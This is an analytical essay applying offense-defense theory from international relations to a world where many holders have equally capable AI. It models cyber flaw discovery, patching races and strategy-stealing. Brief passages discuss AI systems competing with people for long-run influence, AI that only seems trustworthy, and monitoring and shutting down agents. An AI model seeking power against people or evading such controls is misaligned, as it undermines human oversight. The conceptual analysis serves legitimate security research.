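# Offense-Defense Theory and Widely Distributed AI Capabilities

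## What offense-defense theory says and why it is applied to AI

Offense-defense theory is a body of work in international relations whose central claim is that war is more likely when attacking is easier than defending. The offense-defense balance compares the resources needed to attack successfully with those needed to prevent that attack. A situation is offense-dominant when attacking takes fewer resources, and defense-dominant when defending does. Scholars developed the theory to explain wars between states, and others have since applied it to computer networks and artificial intelligence.

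Offense-defense theory bears on whether a balance of power would last if every state, company, group or person (call each of them a holder) could run a highly capable AI model, and all the models were equally good. Equality may not produce a standoff, even though no holder has a weapon that the others lack, because striking first could still be an advantage. For example, having identical pistols does little to protect either of two duelists if whoever fires first wins.

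### Anarchy and the security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic statement of the theory. It begins with anarchy, which in international relations means only that no authority can make the actors keep their agreements. Jervis illustrates this problem with Rousseau's stag hunt. Several hunters will eat well if they all stay at their posts and trap a stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he gets the rabbit and the rest probably go hungry. Everyone prefers the stag, but each hunter will stay only if he trusts the others to stay, and a hunter who voices his doubts makes the others more likely to leave.

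In a 1903 British army memorandum, which Jervis quotes, the official W. G. Nicholson reasoned this way about building a railway toward Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain and Russia both built one, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing, but if only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. He concluded that Britain should build, and did not mention the possibility that neither country would.

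States face a difficulty that the hunters do not, because many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. This is called the security dilemma. Putting bars on a window worries only burglars, but a navy big enough to protect Britain's shipping could also cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended. Two states that want only to keep what they have may therefore arm against each other.

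The severity of the security dilemma depends on how much an actor loses by trusting wrongly. States are hard to destroy, and one that can survive a surprise attack has time to find out what its neighbor wants. Jervis concluded that a world of small states would feel the effects of anarchy much more than a world of large ones. Most potential holders of AI are far smaller than any state, and a hospital, for example, could not easily absorb a mistake. But unlike states, hospitals, companies and private persons have police and courts above them, so anarchy fairly describes their situation only where the law cannot reach the attacker, for instance across a border.

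### Two variables, four worlds

Jervis then asked when one actor's safety comes at another's expense. Part of his answer is the offense-defense balance, which he divided into two questions. The first is whether a defender must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar an opponent spends on forces able to attack. The answer mostly affects arms races. If defense is cheaper, each reaction is smaller than the buildup that provoked it, and the race settles down. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow. If striking first brings victory, tension in a crisis can be enough to start a war that neither side wanted. Later scholars proposed formulas for the balance, and they still disagree about them.

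The other variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Forts cannot be used to invade, and mobile heavy artillery is mainly useful for destroying forts. Many weapons, however, can serve both purposes. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to protect its troops, although such missiles seem purely defensive. When the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognize one another, and they get a warning when another state starts buying offensive weapons.

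Combining the two variables gives Jervis's four worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but a mild one |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

In the doubly dangerous world, peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have the same reasons to use them early. Jervis thought that Europe before 1914 came close to this. Most periods of history resemble the mild case, in which armies can both attack and defend but attacking is harder. Where offense has the advantage but offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, a state can protect itself without alarming others, though even a peaceful state may attack first if the offensive advantage is large enough. In the doubly stable world,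 states rely on defenses such as forts and trenches. Jervis believed that Europe could have lived in this world in the 1900s if its leaders had understood their weapons.

Jervis judged the effect of nuclear weapons to be equivalent to a defensive advantage, even though defense against them is impossible. Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate severely after absorbing an attack, produces this effect because a state gains nothing by destroying an enemy that will destroy it in return.

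### How easy conquest leads to war

Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, expanded this into a list of ten paths from easy conquest to war. Some work through temptation, because aggression brings fewer losses and succeeds more often. Others work through fear. A state that cannot defend its borders wants wider ones, and it strongly resists its neighbors' gains because a neighbor can use a small conquest to make a larger one. States also gain more by striking first and by striking before a rival grows stronger. Governments present each other with faits accomplis, negotiate less, keep more secrets and build arms faster. The last path reinforces itself, since states that believe attack works buy offensive forces, which make conquest easier still.

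Van Evera gives an example of why the military advantage of moving first depends on the offense-defense balance. A surprise attack turns a state that was outnumbered two to one into one that outnumbers its enemy two to one. This reversal means little if conquest takes a three-to-one superiority, but it decides the war if 1.5 to one is enough.

Two of these paths, preemptive and preventive war, are easy to confuse. In a preemptive war, one side attacks because it thinks the other is about to. Its incentive is first-strike advantage, the gain in its chance of winning from attacking first instead of being attacked first. In a preventive war, one side attacks now because it expects the other to be stronger later, even if it expects no attack soon. Two equally matched rivals may have strong reasons to preempt but no reason for preventive war until one of them expects to fall behind.

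Van Evera's main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. Machine guns, barbed wire, trenches and railways had given defenders an enormous advantage, but Europe's armies believed that attackers had the advantage and convinced their governments of this. Van Evera calls this mistake the "cult of the offensive". France adopted a highly offensive war plan in 1913 and Russia another in 1914, and both mobilized preemptively in the July crisis. Germany and Austria had helped cause the crisis, partly to close a window of vulnerability created by a recent arms race. Van Evera finds that nine of his ten paths to war operated in 1914, all except the failure to negotiate.

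So the case is evidence about beliefs. Van Evera finds that war in Europe since 1789 correlates very closely with the perceived offense-defense balance but only loosely with the actual one. He did the coding himself from standard histories and admits that some of the data are sketchy. He also reports the political scientist James Fearon's objection that easy conquest should make states more careful, since the loser may lose everything. Van Evera accepts the logic but found very few policymakers who reasoned that way.

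### From a race to a crowd

Much of the recent writing that applies these ideas to AI is about one country getting ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that competition between the United States and China could create fears of a sudden shift in power, and that even unfounded fears might make states quick to use force. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns of a feedback loop in which an early lead speeds up work on the next generation of systems, giving rivals reason to act before the loop starts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) raises the possibility that governments would accept a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining an advantage that threatened their sovereignty. These are deductions from theory, and all of them concern a leader and its pursuers.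 If everybody had the same AI, there would be no leader to stop, and the motive for preventive action would have to come from something else, such as a holder's fear that the equality was temporary.

Open-weight models are the main reason to take the equal case seriously. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) stresses that nobody can recall weights after release, and that users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which people who download an open one don't have to spend. In February 2026 the report put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. Capabilities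 also spread from closed models through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The other development is the AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. Developers build one by surrounding a model with software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools. The model plans a step, takes it, looks at the result and plans again. Agents affect the balance of power by changing what a small group can do. A group that could never have recruited a hundred skilled hackers might run a hundred agents, if it can pay for the computing.

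Access to the same model does not make holders equally powerful, because they differ in skill and in how much computing power they have to run it. Bengio and colleagues describe how models solve harder problems when given more computation to work through intermediate steps, so a rich holder gets better answers from the same weights and can also run more copies. Many users will not know how to remove a safeguard or build a good agent, and in early 2026 fewer than one person in ten was using AI at all across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

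Holders also differ in their exposure to attack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that an intruder can use any flaw the defender has not yet found and fixed, while the defender has to look for all of them. A better tool for finding flaws helps only the defenders who invest in using it, so a large bank and a rural clinic could download the same model and still be far from equally protected.

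### What counts as attack and defense

Jervis defined the offensive advantage in terms of armies and territory, so "offense" and "defense" need new definitions when the theory is applied to AI. In cyber operations, offense means getting into someone's computers to steal, alter or destroy what is on them. Defense means finding and fixing flaws, isolating infected machines, and keeping backups to rebuild from.

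In persuasion, an attacker tries to shift what people believe or do. Not all persuasion is an attack, and the worrying kind is what Bengio and colleagues call manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness. Defenders can teach people to judge sources, label or detect synthetic material, and publish corrections. The analogy with war is weakest here because the attacker captures nothing visible and the defender may lose without noticing.

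With autonomous agents, attack means sending software to break into systems, take over accounts or disrupt an opponent's operations without a person directing each step. Defense consists of limiting what agents can access, monitoring them, and being able to shut them down. Rendall and colleagues point to extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced AI systems, so a holder that relies on agents for its defense also gives its enemies something new to attack.

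Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A program that finds flaws in software serves both a defender who wants to fix them and an intruder who wants to exploit them. Rivals also cannot easily inspect each other's arsenals because, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. There are exceptions, such as offline backups, which threaten nobody, much like forts. But most of the technology belongs in the top row of Jervis's table, where the offense-defense balance alone determines whether rivals face a mild security dilemma or the doubly dangerous world.

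The pessimistic argument about a world with many roughly equal holders of capable AI has four steps. First, capable AI spreads until its holders are roughly equal. Second, AI helps attack more than defense, so equality does not make them safe. Third, holders who recognize this attack first, because they fear an imminent attack or expect to fall behind. Fourth, the winners take what the losers had and fight again until one is left. The argument fails if any step is false. Defenders might use the same models to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, or holders might keep enough ability to retaliate that striking first gains nothing. Wars might also ruin their winners. Van Evera's history offers precedents both for and against the fourth step. Ancient China went from about two hundred states to one as conquest grew easier, but by his count no great power permanently lost its sovereignty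 between 1789 and the 1990s.

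## How the balance is defined and measured

Judging whether AI helps attackers more than defenders requires a way to measure the balance between them. Scholars have proposed several measures, and people who use different ones can disagree about which side has the advantage in the same conflict.

### The cost ratio

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann proposed a standard definition in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?* (1998): the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. If the defender has spent $1 billion and an attacker would need to spend $3 billion to break through, the ratio is 3:1 and defense has the advantage. At 1:2, the attacker needs to spend only half as much as the defender has.

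The ratio is useful only if it leaves out other reasons for winning. Glaser and Kaufmann set wealth aside because a rich country may overrun a poor one even where attacking is expensive. They also hold skill constant by assuming that both sides make the best use of the weapons available. If a defending army loses because its generals misused their tanks, its defeat is not evidence that tanks favor attack.

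Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, warns against confusing the offense-defense balance with the balance of power. A state that learns to use a new weapon before its rivals will win more of the wars it starts, but it may also defend itself better. Germany's tanks are the usual example of an offensive weapon. If they would have worked just as well when Germany was attacked, they made Germany stronger without favoring offense. Similarly, a company whose AI agents can break into every rival's network may simply have better agents, which could protect its own network equally well.

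The ratio also depends on what the attacker wants. In an example from a 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct, the invented country Countryland must spend three times as much as Nationplace to seize half of Nationplace's territory. But Nationplace's small population would be spread too thin to defend the whole country, so the ratio for seizing all of it is only 1:1. Cyberattacks seldom aim at territory, so stating the aim is even more important. Stealing a hospital's records and shutting the hospital down for a month have different costs, and good backups help only against the shutdown.

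### From costs to chances of winning

A cost ratio gives the price of a successful attack but not the chance of success for an attacker who spends more or less than that. For this, economists and political scientists use a contest success function, a formula that turns the resources of two sides into each side's chance of winning. A common form is:

P = A^r / (A^r + (bD)^r)

P is the attacker's chance of winning, and A and D are the resources of the attacker and the defender. The defender's advantage, b, is the number of dollars of attack that one dollar of defense can match. The exponent r is decisiveness, or how strongly having more resources raises a side's chance of winning.

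When A is exactly b times D, the attacker's chance is 50% whatever the value of r. So b is Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio, if a "successful" attack means one with even odds. When the two sides have equal resources, the formula shrinks to P = 1/(1 + b^r), which gives the attacker these chances:

| | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **b = 2 (defense has the advantage)** | 33% | 20% | 6% |
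| **b = 1 (neither does)** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| **b = 1/2 (offense has the advantage)** | 67% | 80% | 94% |

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) uses the version with r = 1 to model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Its balance term is m = 1/b, so a higher m favors the attacker.

The formula simplifies a great deal. It assumes that one side always wins, so it leaves out stalemates. It covers a single contest, although a small advantage can add up over many contests. It also depends only on the ratio of A to D, so doubling both sides' resources doesn't change the result. That may be wrong for AI.

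### Defender's advantage, decisiveness and first-strike advantage

In debates about AI, "offense-dominant" can mean a low b, a high r or a large gain from striking first. One of these can change without the others.

When b = 1, neither attack nor defense has the advantage. If the attacker then has 20% more resources than the defender, its chance of winning is 55% when r = 1 but 86% when r = 10. A defender with the same lead would benefit just as much. If AI raised r, small differences in computing power could decide conflicts even though attack had gained no advantage over defense. Fearon makes a similar point about stalemates. An invention that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely doesn't favor the attacker, but many writers would call it offensive because wars become shorter and more territory changes hands.

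First-strike advantage depends on surprise. Suppose that b = 2, r = 1 and the two sides have equal forces. An attack on a prepared enemy succeeds 33% of the time. If a surprise attack destroys three quarters of the enemy's forces before the fighting starts, the remaining quarter, counted double, is worth half the attacker's force. The attacker then wins 67% of the time, and the side that waited wins only 33%. Both sides therefore have a strong reason to strike first, even though each dollar of surviving defense still counts for two.

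Bressler and colleagues define the attacker as the side that strikes first, so m covers both offensive advantage and first-strike advantage. This works for their examples, such as Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, but less well when an attack takes few resources and leaves the victim able to hit back. Breaking into a company's email, for example, may take very little but do nothing to stop the company's government from retaliating.

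Some definitions written for AI are broader still. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, combine how easy offensive and defensive applications are to build, how well they work, and how they affect society. They also treat society as a whole as the defender. This definition suits their purpose of judging the overall effect of releasing a model, but it cannot show whether two particular holders have reason to fear each other. It also combines factors that may favor different sides. Deepfakes are easy to make, for example, but that alone doesn't show how often they change anyone's mind.

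### Two balances for every pair

Any two rivals have two cost ratios, because either could be the attacker. In the Course Correct essay, Countryland must spend $3 on attack for each $1 that Nationplace spends on defense, a ratio of 3:1. When Nationplace attacks, the ratio is 1:6, because Countryland is badly exposed and Nationplace has built its forces for attack.

The essay multiplies the two ratios, an idea it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann. The product of 3/1 and 1/6 is 1/2, so the "compound" balance is 1:2 and favors offense. Both sides would rather attack than defend, because Countryland is bad at attacking Nationplace but even worse at defending against it, while Nationplace is good at both but better at attacking.

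The contest success function converts this into chances of winning. If the two countries have equal resources and r = 1, Countryland wins 25% of the time when it attacks and 14% when it defends. Nationplace wins 86% of the time when it attacks and 75% when it defends. Each gains about 11 percentage points by going first. In this formula, going first helps both sides whenever the compound balance favors offense, regardless of their resources or the value of r.

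Countryland still loses three times out of four when it attacks, so it has reason to attack only if it thinks Nationplace is about to attack anyway. Fortifications could remove even this reason. If they raised the cost of Nationplace's attack until the ratio for that attack was 1:1, the compound balance would be 3:1, and each side would do better by letting the other attack first.

### Why a crowd has no single figure

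A hundred holders, each able to attack any of the others, have 9,900 cost ratios among them, and a change that improves one ratio can worsen another. In the essay, a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled biological weapons but fears that a disease would spread back to its own people. Countryland then builds impenetrable walls against both neighbors, which removes that fear. The compound balance between Countryland and Nationplace is now 3:1, but the balance between Countryland and Stateground is 1:50.

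One way to combine the two ratios is to take their geometric mean, the square root of their product, which is about 1:4 in favor of offense. But an average can hide a severe imbalance in one pair. With ten pairs at 3:1 and one at 1:50, the geometric mean would be nearly 2:1 in favor of defense, although one country could still devastate another cheaply. The essay also considers weighting conflicts by the harm they would do, or asking whether any single pair has passed a danger point. It doesn't choose among these methods, which can disagree about whether offense or defense is favored.

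Fearon gives more reasons to doubt that anyone could calculate a figure for the whole world. Several inventions usually arrive at once. In the nineteenth century armies became much more mobile, which might help attackers, but breech-loading rifles gave them more firepower, which might help defenders. The same invention can even favor offense for one state and defense for another. Lynn-Jones (2001), in *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?*, is more sympathetic to the theory than Fearon but concludes that scholars should stop trying to define "the" balance. There may be different balances for the world, a region and a pair of states.

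Fearon instead measures the balance by how wars turned out. If wars between roughly equal opponents are long and change little territory, defense has the advantage, and if they are short and decisive, offense does. By this measure, defense had the advantage in Europe from 1648 to 1789, and offense was stronger from 1815 to 1914. Yet wars were more common in the earlier period. This is the opposite of what offense-defense theory predicts, but it fits Fearon's view that easy conquest makes leaders careful.

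Some of the history Fearon reviews fits the theory. Neighbors have fought far more often than distant states, and the major powers have avoided war with one another since nuclear weapons appeared. Fearon also admits that his measure cannot fully separate offensive advantage from decisiveness, so wars after 1815 may have been quick without favoring the attacker. But his criticism of Van Evera's evidence is strong. Van Evera found support for the theory partly by counting diplomacy, such as Britain's readiness to oppose aggressors, as part of the balance, which comes close to saying that war is rarer when states try to prevent it.

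Fearon's method needs intervals of about fifty years to collect enough wars. Leading AI models are out of date within months, so a similar record of AI conflicts would mostly describe systems no longer in use.

### Technology, skill and organization

Offense-defense theorists have often assumed that inventions that make armies more mobile help attackers, while those that add firepower help defenders. Lieber (2000), in *Grasping the Technological Peace*, examined railroads, the revolution in artillery and small arms, tanks and nuclear weapons, and challenged this assumption. Lynn-Jones counts Lieber among several critics who tested offense-defense theory against past battles and wars and concluded that it failed. Tanks are hard to classify because, as Fearon points out, many scholars believe that they gave offense the advantage in the 1930s, but also that defense had the advantage between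 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which both had many tanks.

Armies can also use the same weapon very differently. In 1940 Germany put nearly all its armor into ten independent divisions that could race ahead of the infantry, while France kept more of its tanks with the infantry. *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (Biddle, 2001) argues that such strategic and tactical choices determine the balance more than technology does, and reports that a theory based on them outperforms the older one. Glaser and Kaufmann could reply that these are differences in skill, which their ratio deliberately excludes. But their ratio then predicts less the more often skill decides wars.

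*What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton 2017) extends this criticism to computer networks. It compares the value of an attack minus its cost with the value of defending minus its cost. These costs depend mainly on how well each organization manages complicated technology and on how complicated its goal is, so no single balance applies to cyberspace as a whole. For example, a skilled intruder may have a large advantage over a badly run company but none over a well-run one.

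Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American-Israeli computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. Producing a precise physical effect through software is hard and expensive, whereas stealing information is fairly simple. Slayton estimates that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost the defenders. However, both sides probably valued the outcome so highly that cost had little influence on their decisions, which is a problem for any measure based on cost alone. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, objects that Stuxnet is likely an outlier and that Slayton's framework is hard to apply, but agrees that the skill of security professionals is the variable to study.

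If Slayton is right, AI poses an unusual problem for the cost ratio. Glaser and Kaufmann hold skill constant to isolate the effect of technology, but an AI model is a technology that supplies skill. It might help a novice intruder more than an expert one, or let a small hospital find flaws that it could never have paid a specialist to look for. AI cannot supply good management as easily, because the hospital still has to know which machines it owns and decide when to take them offline for repair.

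*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments from the literature for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one, and considers how advances in AI might change each. Lohn concluded that the field has too many aspects for a single answer. AI would strengthen some arguments, weaken others and leave the rest unchanged.

### Does the balance ever change?

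The economic writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that AI will change the offense-defense balance much. In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* (2023), he notes that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware, while still a problem, haven't taken over the internet, and no country has gained a decisive advantage. Reading a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. Deaths in war, as a share of world population, varied greatly from year to year between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-run trend.

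Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that favors one activity may not change who has power. He also argues that defenders adapt. Accurate rifles made it much easier to shoot a president from a distance, but presidents now travel in armored cars and stand behind bulletproof glass. If $10,000 of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would pay for any effective defense that cost less than losing its carriers.

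The argument about adaptation is plausible, but adaptation can keep outcomes stable even when the balance shifts. By Glaser and Kaufmann's definition, rifles shifted the balance toward attack because they made protecting a president more expensive. Adaptation also requires an effective defense that the defender can afford.

Deaths in war are weak evidence about the offense-defense balance. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, points out that an advantage for defense can make wars longer and so deadlier, as in the First World War. The reply suggests looking at territory instead. Four countries now control about 30% of the world's land, far more than the four largest political units could have controlled in the distant past. That fits a long history of successful conquest, although it might also reflect the balance of power.

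According to the reply, the worst wars have also become deadlier. Before 1600 no conflict on Tabarrok's graph killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people in the world, but several did in each later century. A commenter argues instead that modern wars draw in more of the world at once, and that earlier wars could be just as terrible for those involved. The English Civil War, for example, killed perhaps 4.5% of the local population. So these figures don't settle the matter either.

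In comments on Tabarrok's essay, Ben Stewart objects that specific inventions clearly have shifted the balance. Castles, for example, helped defenders until cannon could break their walls. Wei Dai adds that someone who wants to destroy the world with a biological weapon has nothing to defend, so the need to both attack and defend would not restrain them. This matters more as capable AI spreads to individuals and small groups, since they have fewer assets to protect than states.

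Tabarrok's evidence is still a good reason to doubt that AI will give attackers a permanent advantage. But the reply to his essay argues that a temporary advantage may be enough to do lasting harm. If a state conquers its neighbor during a brief period when attacking is easy, the neighbor does not regain its independence when defenses improve. A temporary advantage might even make attack more likely, because a state that expects to lose it has a reason to use it quickly.

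## Whether equal access leaves the balance unchanged

One argument against worrying about widespread AI is that its effects on attack and defense will cancel out. If attackers and defenders get the same new model, both become more capable, but neither gains an advantage over the other. In the same way, doubling the strength of both teams in a tug of war doesn't help either team win.

Much of offense-defense theory assumes that the balance stays the same when both sides' resources grow in proportion. For example, the common form of the contest success function depends only on the ratio of the two sides' resources. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds the same assumption in Lynn-Jones's definition of the balance. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the definition implies that $6 million is just enough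 to defeat $2 million. Tabarrok's observation that cheaper computing did not let hackers take over the internet gives some support to the argument that equal gains cancel out.

### Strategy-stealing

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) applies similar reasoning to a contest between people and AI systems with different goals. Suppose the AI systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI systems, the contest has 100 equal competitors. Each can expect an equal share, so people would keep 99% on average. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

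The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever strategy AI systems use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people can use an equivalent one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning resources they can later use for whatever they want. The name comes from game theory. In symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could use it too.

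Christiano assumes this for the sake of argument, and he and Wei Dai discuss several conditions for it in the comments. People need AI that works for them as capably as the other systems work for themselves. It must be able to judge which resources will be useful later, even when its users cannot. People must also care about the distant future as much as their rivals do, or they start with a one-time handicap. And they must keep competing instead of handing their resources to an AI that only seemed trustworthy.

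Wei Dai doubts that these conditions are easy to meet. People may be unable to copy a strategy they don't understand, and an AI that defers to its users' mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. If speed matters, people may also copy a strategy too late. Even a one-time handicap could deprive people of much of the future's potential value.

The assumption could be true in a very violent world. A company can copy a rival's method of breaking into networks, but this does not protect its own network. The 99% is also only an average, so some groups could still lose everything.

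### When both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe studied what happens when both sides increase their investment in the same proportion. A wall along half of a country's border achieves little, since invaders can go around it, but a wall twice as long leaves no way around. France did not extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in the Second World War. If both countries had been able to spend twice as much, France might have held out better.

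"How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?" models a ground invasion in which the attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. The defender does not know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates its own. In one example, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through, and at most one unit of its troops can usefully fight there. When each side has one unit in total, the defender has a tenth of a unit at each point, and 0.8 of a unit breaks through. With three units each, the attacker can send one unit to each of three points, and a total of 1.2 units break through. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, and the attacker cannot fit enough troops into any of them to break through.

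The search for software flaws can follow the same pattern, with equal growth in investment favoring offense at first and defense later. The most useful flaws to an attacker are zero-days, which the software's developers and users do not know about. Suppose that a program has ten flaws and each side finds some of them at random. If each side finds one, the attacker will hold an average of 0.9 flaws that the defender has missed. If each finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it falls back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero.

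Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. First, fully covering a weak point must stop attacks there. Second, defenders who spend enough must be able to cover every weak point. Third, attackers must be able to find gaps at lower levels of spending. Fourth, one gap must be enough for a worthwhile attack, and an attacker who finds none must fail.

Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping one missile, then on average two of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and twenty of a hundred get past a hundred. A ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides add more. Drones might differ because defensive drones can hover in place and take on several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe consider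 this far from certain.

The main difficulty with applying the model to software is that developers write new code all the time, so the supply of flaws may never run out. The model assumes that nobody adds flaws during the contest. AI may help defenders find old flaws, but it may also help companies produce more software with new ones. Defenders benefit in the long run only if they find flaws faster than developers create them.

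### An example with 20 flaws

A simplified case turns this into a chance of being attacked successfully. Suppose that a program has 20 flaws and that each side finds any particular flaw with probability x. The attacker succeeds if it has at least one flaw that the defender missed. For a single flaw the chance of this is x(1 − x), so the attacker's overall chance of success is:

P = 1 − (1 − x(1 − x))^20

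The expression x(1 − x) applies when the defender fixes every flaw it finds across all systems. If each fix reaches only 90% of systems, the chance that a given system is protected against a flaw falls from x to 0.9x, and the expression becomes x(1 − 0.9x).

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Attacker's success if fixes reach every system | Attacker's success if fixes reach 90% of systems |
|---|---|---|
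| 5% | 62% | 62% |
| 50% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 85% | 98% |
| 99% | 18% | 90% |
| 100% | 0% | 88% |

Both sides have equally good tools in every row, but the attacker's chance of success varies widely. A model that raised the share of flaws each side finds from 5% to 50% would make a successful attack almost certain. Even if fixes reached every system, defenders would be worse off than they were at the start until both sides could find more than 95% of the flaws.

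Incomplete repairs can wipe out the defender's eventual gain. If both sides find all 20 flaws and each fix reaches 90% of systems, the attacker has an 88% chance of finding at least one flaw still unfixed on its target. Each fix would have to reach 99% of systems to lower that chance to 18%. This calculation assumes that each fix misses systems independently of the others. If the same neglected machines miss every fix, 90% of systems are safe and the rest are completely exposed. That is better for most owners but does little to help a company with a few neglected machines on its network.

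The example also assumes that the two sides search independently, which may be wrong if they use the same model. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. If both sides found exactly the same flaws, a defender that fixed each one before the attacker could use it would leave the attacker nothing to exploit, however many flaws remained undiscovered.

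Lohn illustrates how much this matters with an example in which a defender's AI agent finds and blocks a million possible methods of attack, while an attacker's weaker agent finds only a thousand. If both agents find methods at random, the attacker needs just one that is not among the defender's million. But if the stronger agent finds everything that the weaker one does, all of the attacker's methods are already blocked. Defenders may therefore be safer when attackers use the same model as they do than when attackers use a different one of equal quality. An attacker can try to reduce the overlap, for example by running the model for longer or directing it to parts of the program that the defender has neglected.

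### When both sides work faster

The 20-flaw example leaves out time, and AI may matter most by speeding things up. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats unpatched flaws as a queue, which each flaw leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. In the paper's example, five new flaws appear per unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. When AI makes everything four times as fast, the typical length of the queue stays the same, but attackers exploit 8.24 flaws per unit of time. If everything except the defenders speeds up, attackers exploit 13.23.

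The cancellation argument is partly right here, because attackers exploit about 41% of new flaws both before and after the equal speed-up. But a company that suffers four times as many break-ins each year is worse off, even if it stops the same share of attempts.

The result also depends on the assumption that new flaws appear four times as fast. If they kept appearing at the same rate while both sides sped up, defenders would go from having the capacity to patch half of the new flaws to having twice the capacity they need. When defenders have this much capacity in another of the paper's examples, attackers exploit only 0.29 flaws for every 100 new ones.

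*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a contest between a defender and an attacker over a software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and release it, then wait nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or study the released patch to work out what it fixes. A better AI model makes each side more likely to complete a step in any given week, but it does not shorten the nine weeks users take to install the patch.

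Landolt and colleagues compare five AI models, from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When both sides move from the weakest model to the strongest, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's losses hardly change, from 13.79 to 13.22, where 1 is the damage from using an exploit for a week before anyone has installed the patch. If the defender has Mythos Preview while the attacker still has the previous model, losses fall to 9.47 and attack frequency to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defender's safety depends on the gap between the two sides' capabilities, and therefore argue for giving defenders early access.

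Their estimates also suggest that these models improved more at attack than at defense. With GPT-4o, a defender working on a single flaw would need about 35 weeks on average to release a patch, and an attacker would need about 39 weeks to build an exploit from its own discovery. With Mythos Preview, the defender would need about 10 weeks and the attacker about 7. The attacker overtakes the defender because its chance of building an exploit each week rises more than sixfold, while the defender's chances of writing and testing a patch roughly triple. The result therefore depends partly on these particular models' skills, and a later model that was better at patching could reverse it.

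These numbers are uncertain, since nobody measured the weekly chances of success. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances from benchmark results. They also assume that the attacker cares only about doing damage, which probably exaggerates the harm, and that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which makes defense look easier than it is.

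*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models many attackers targeting the same flaw, with each attracting others, as might happen if they share a working exploit. In the paper's main model, the defender has to both discover flaws and work through its queue of patches faster than the number of attackers grows. If it does either too slowly, a few flaws that stay open for an unusually long time attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits per flaw becomes infinite.

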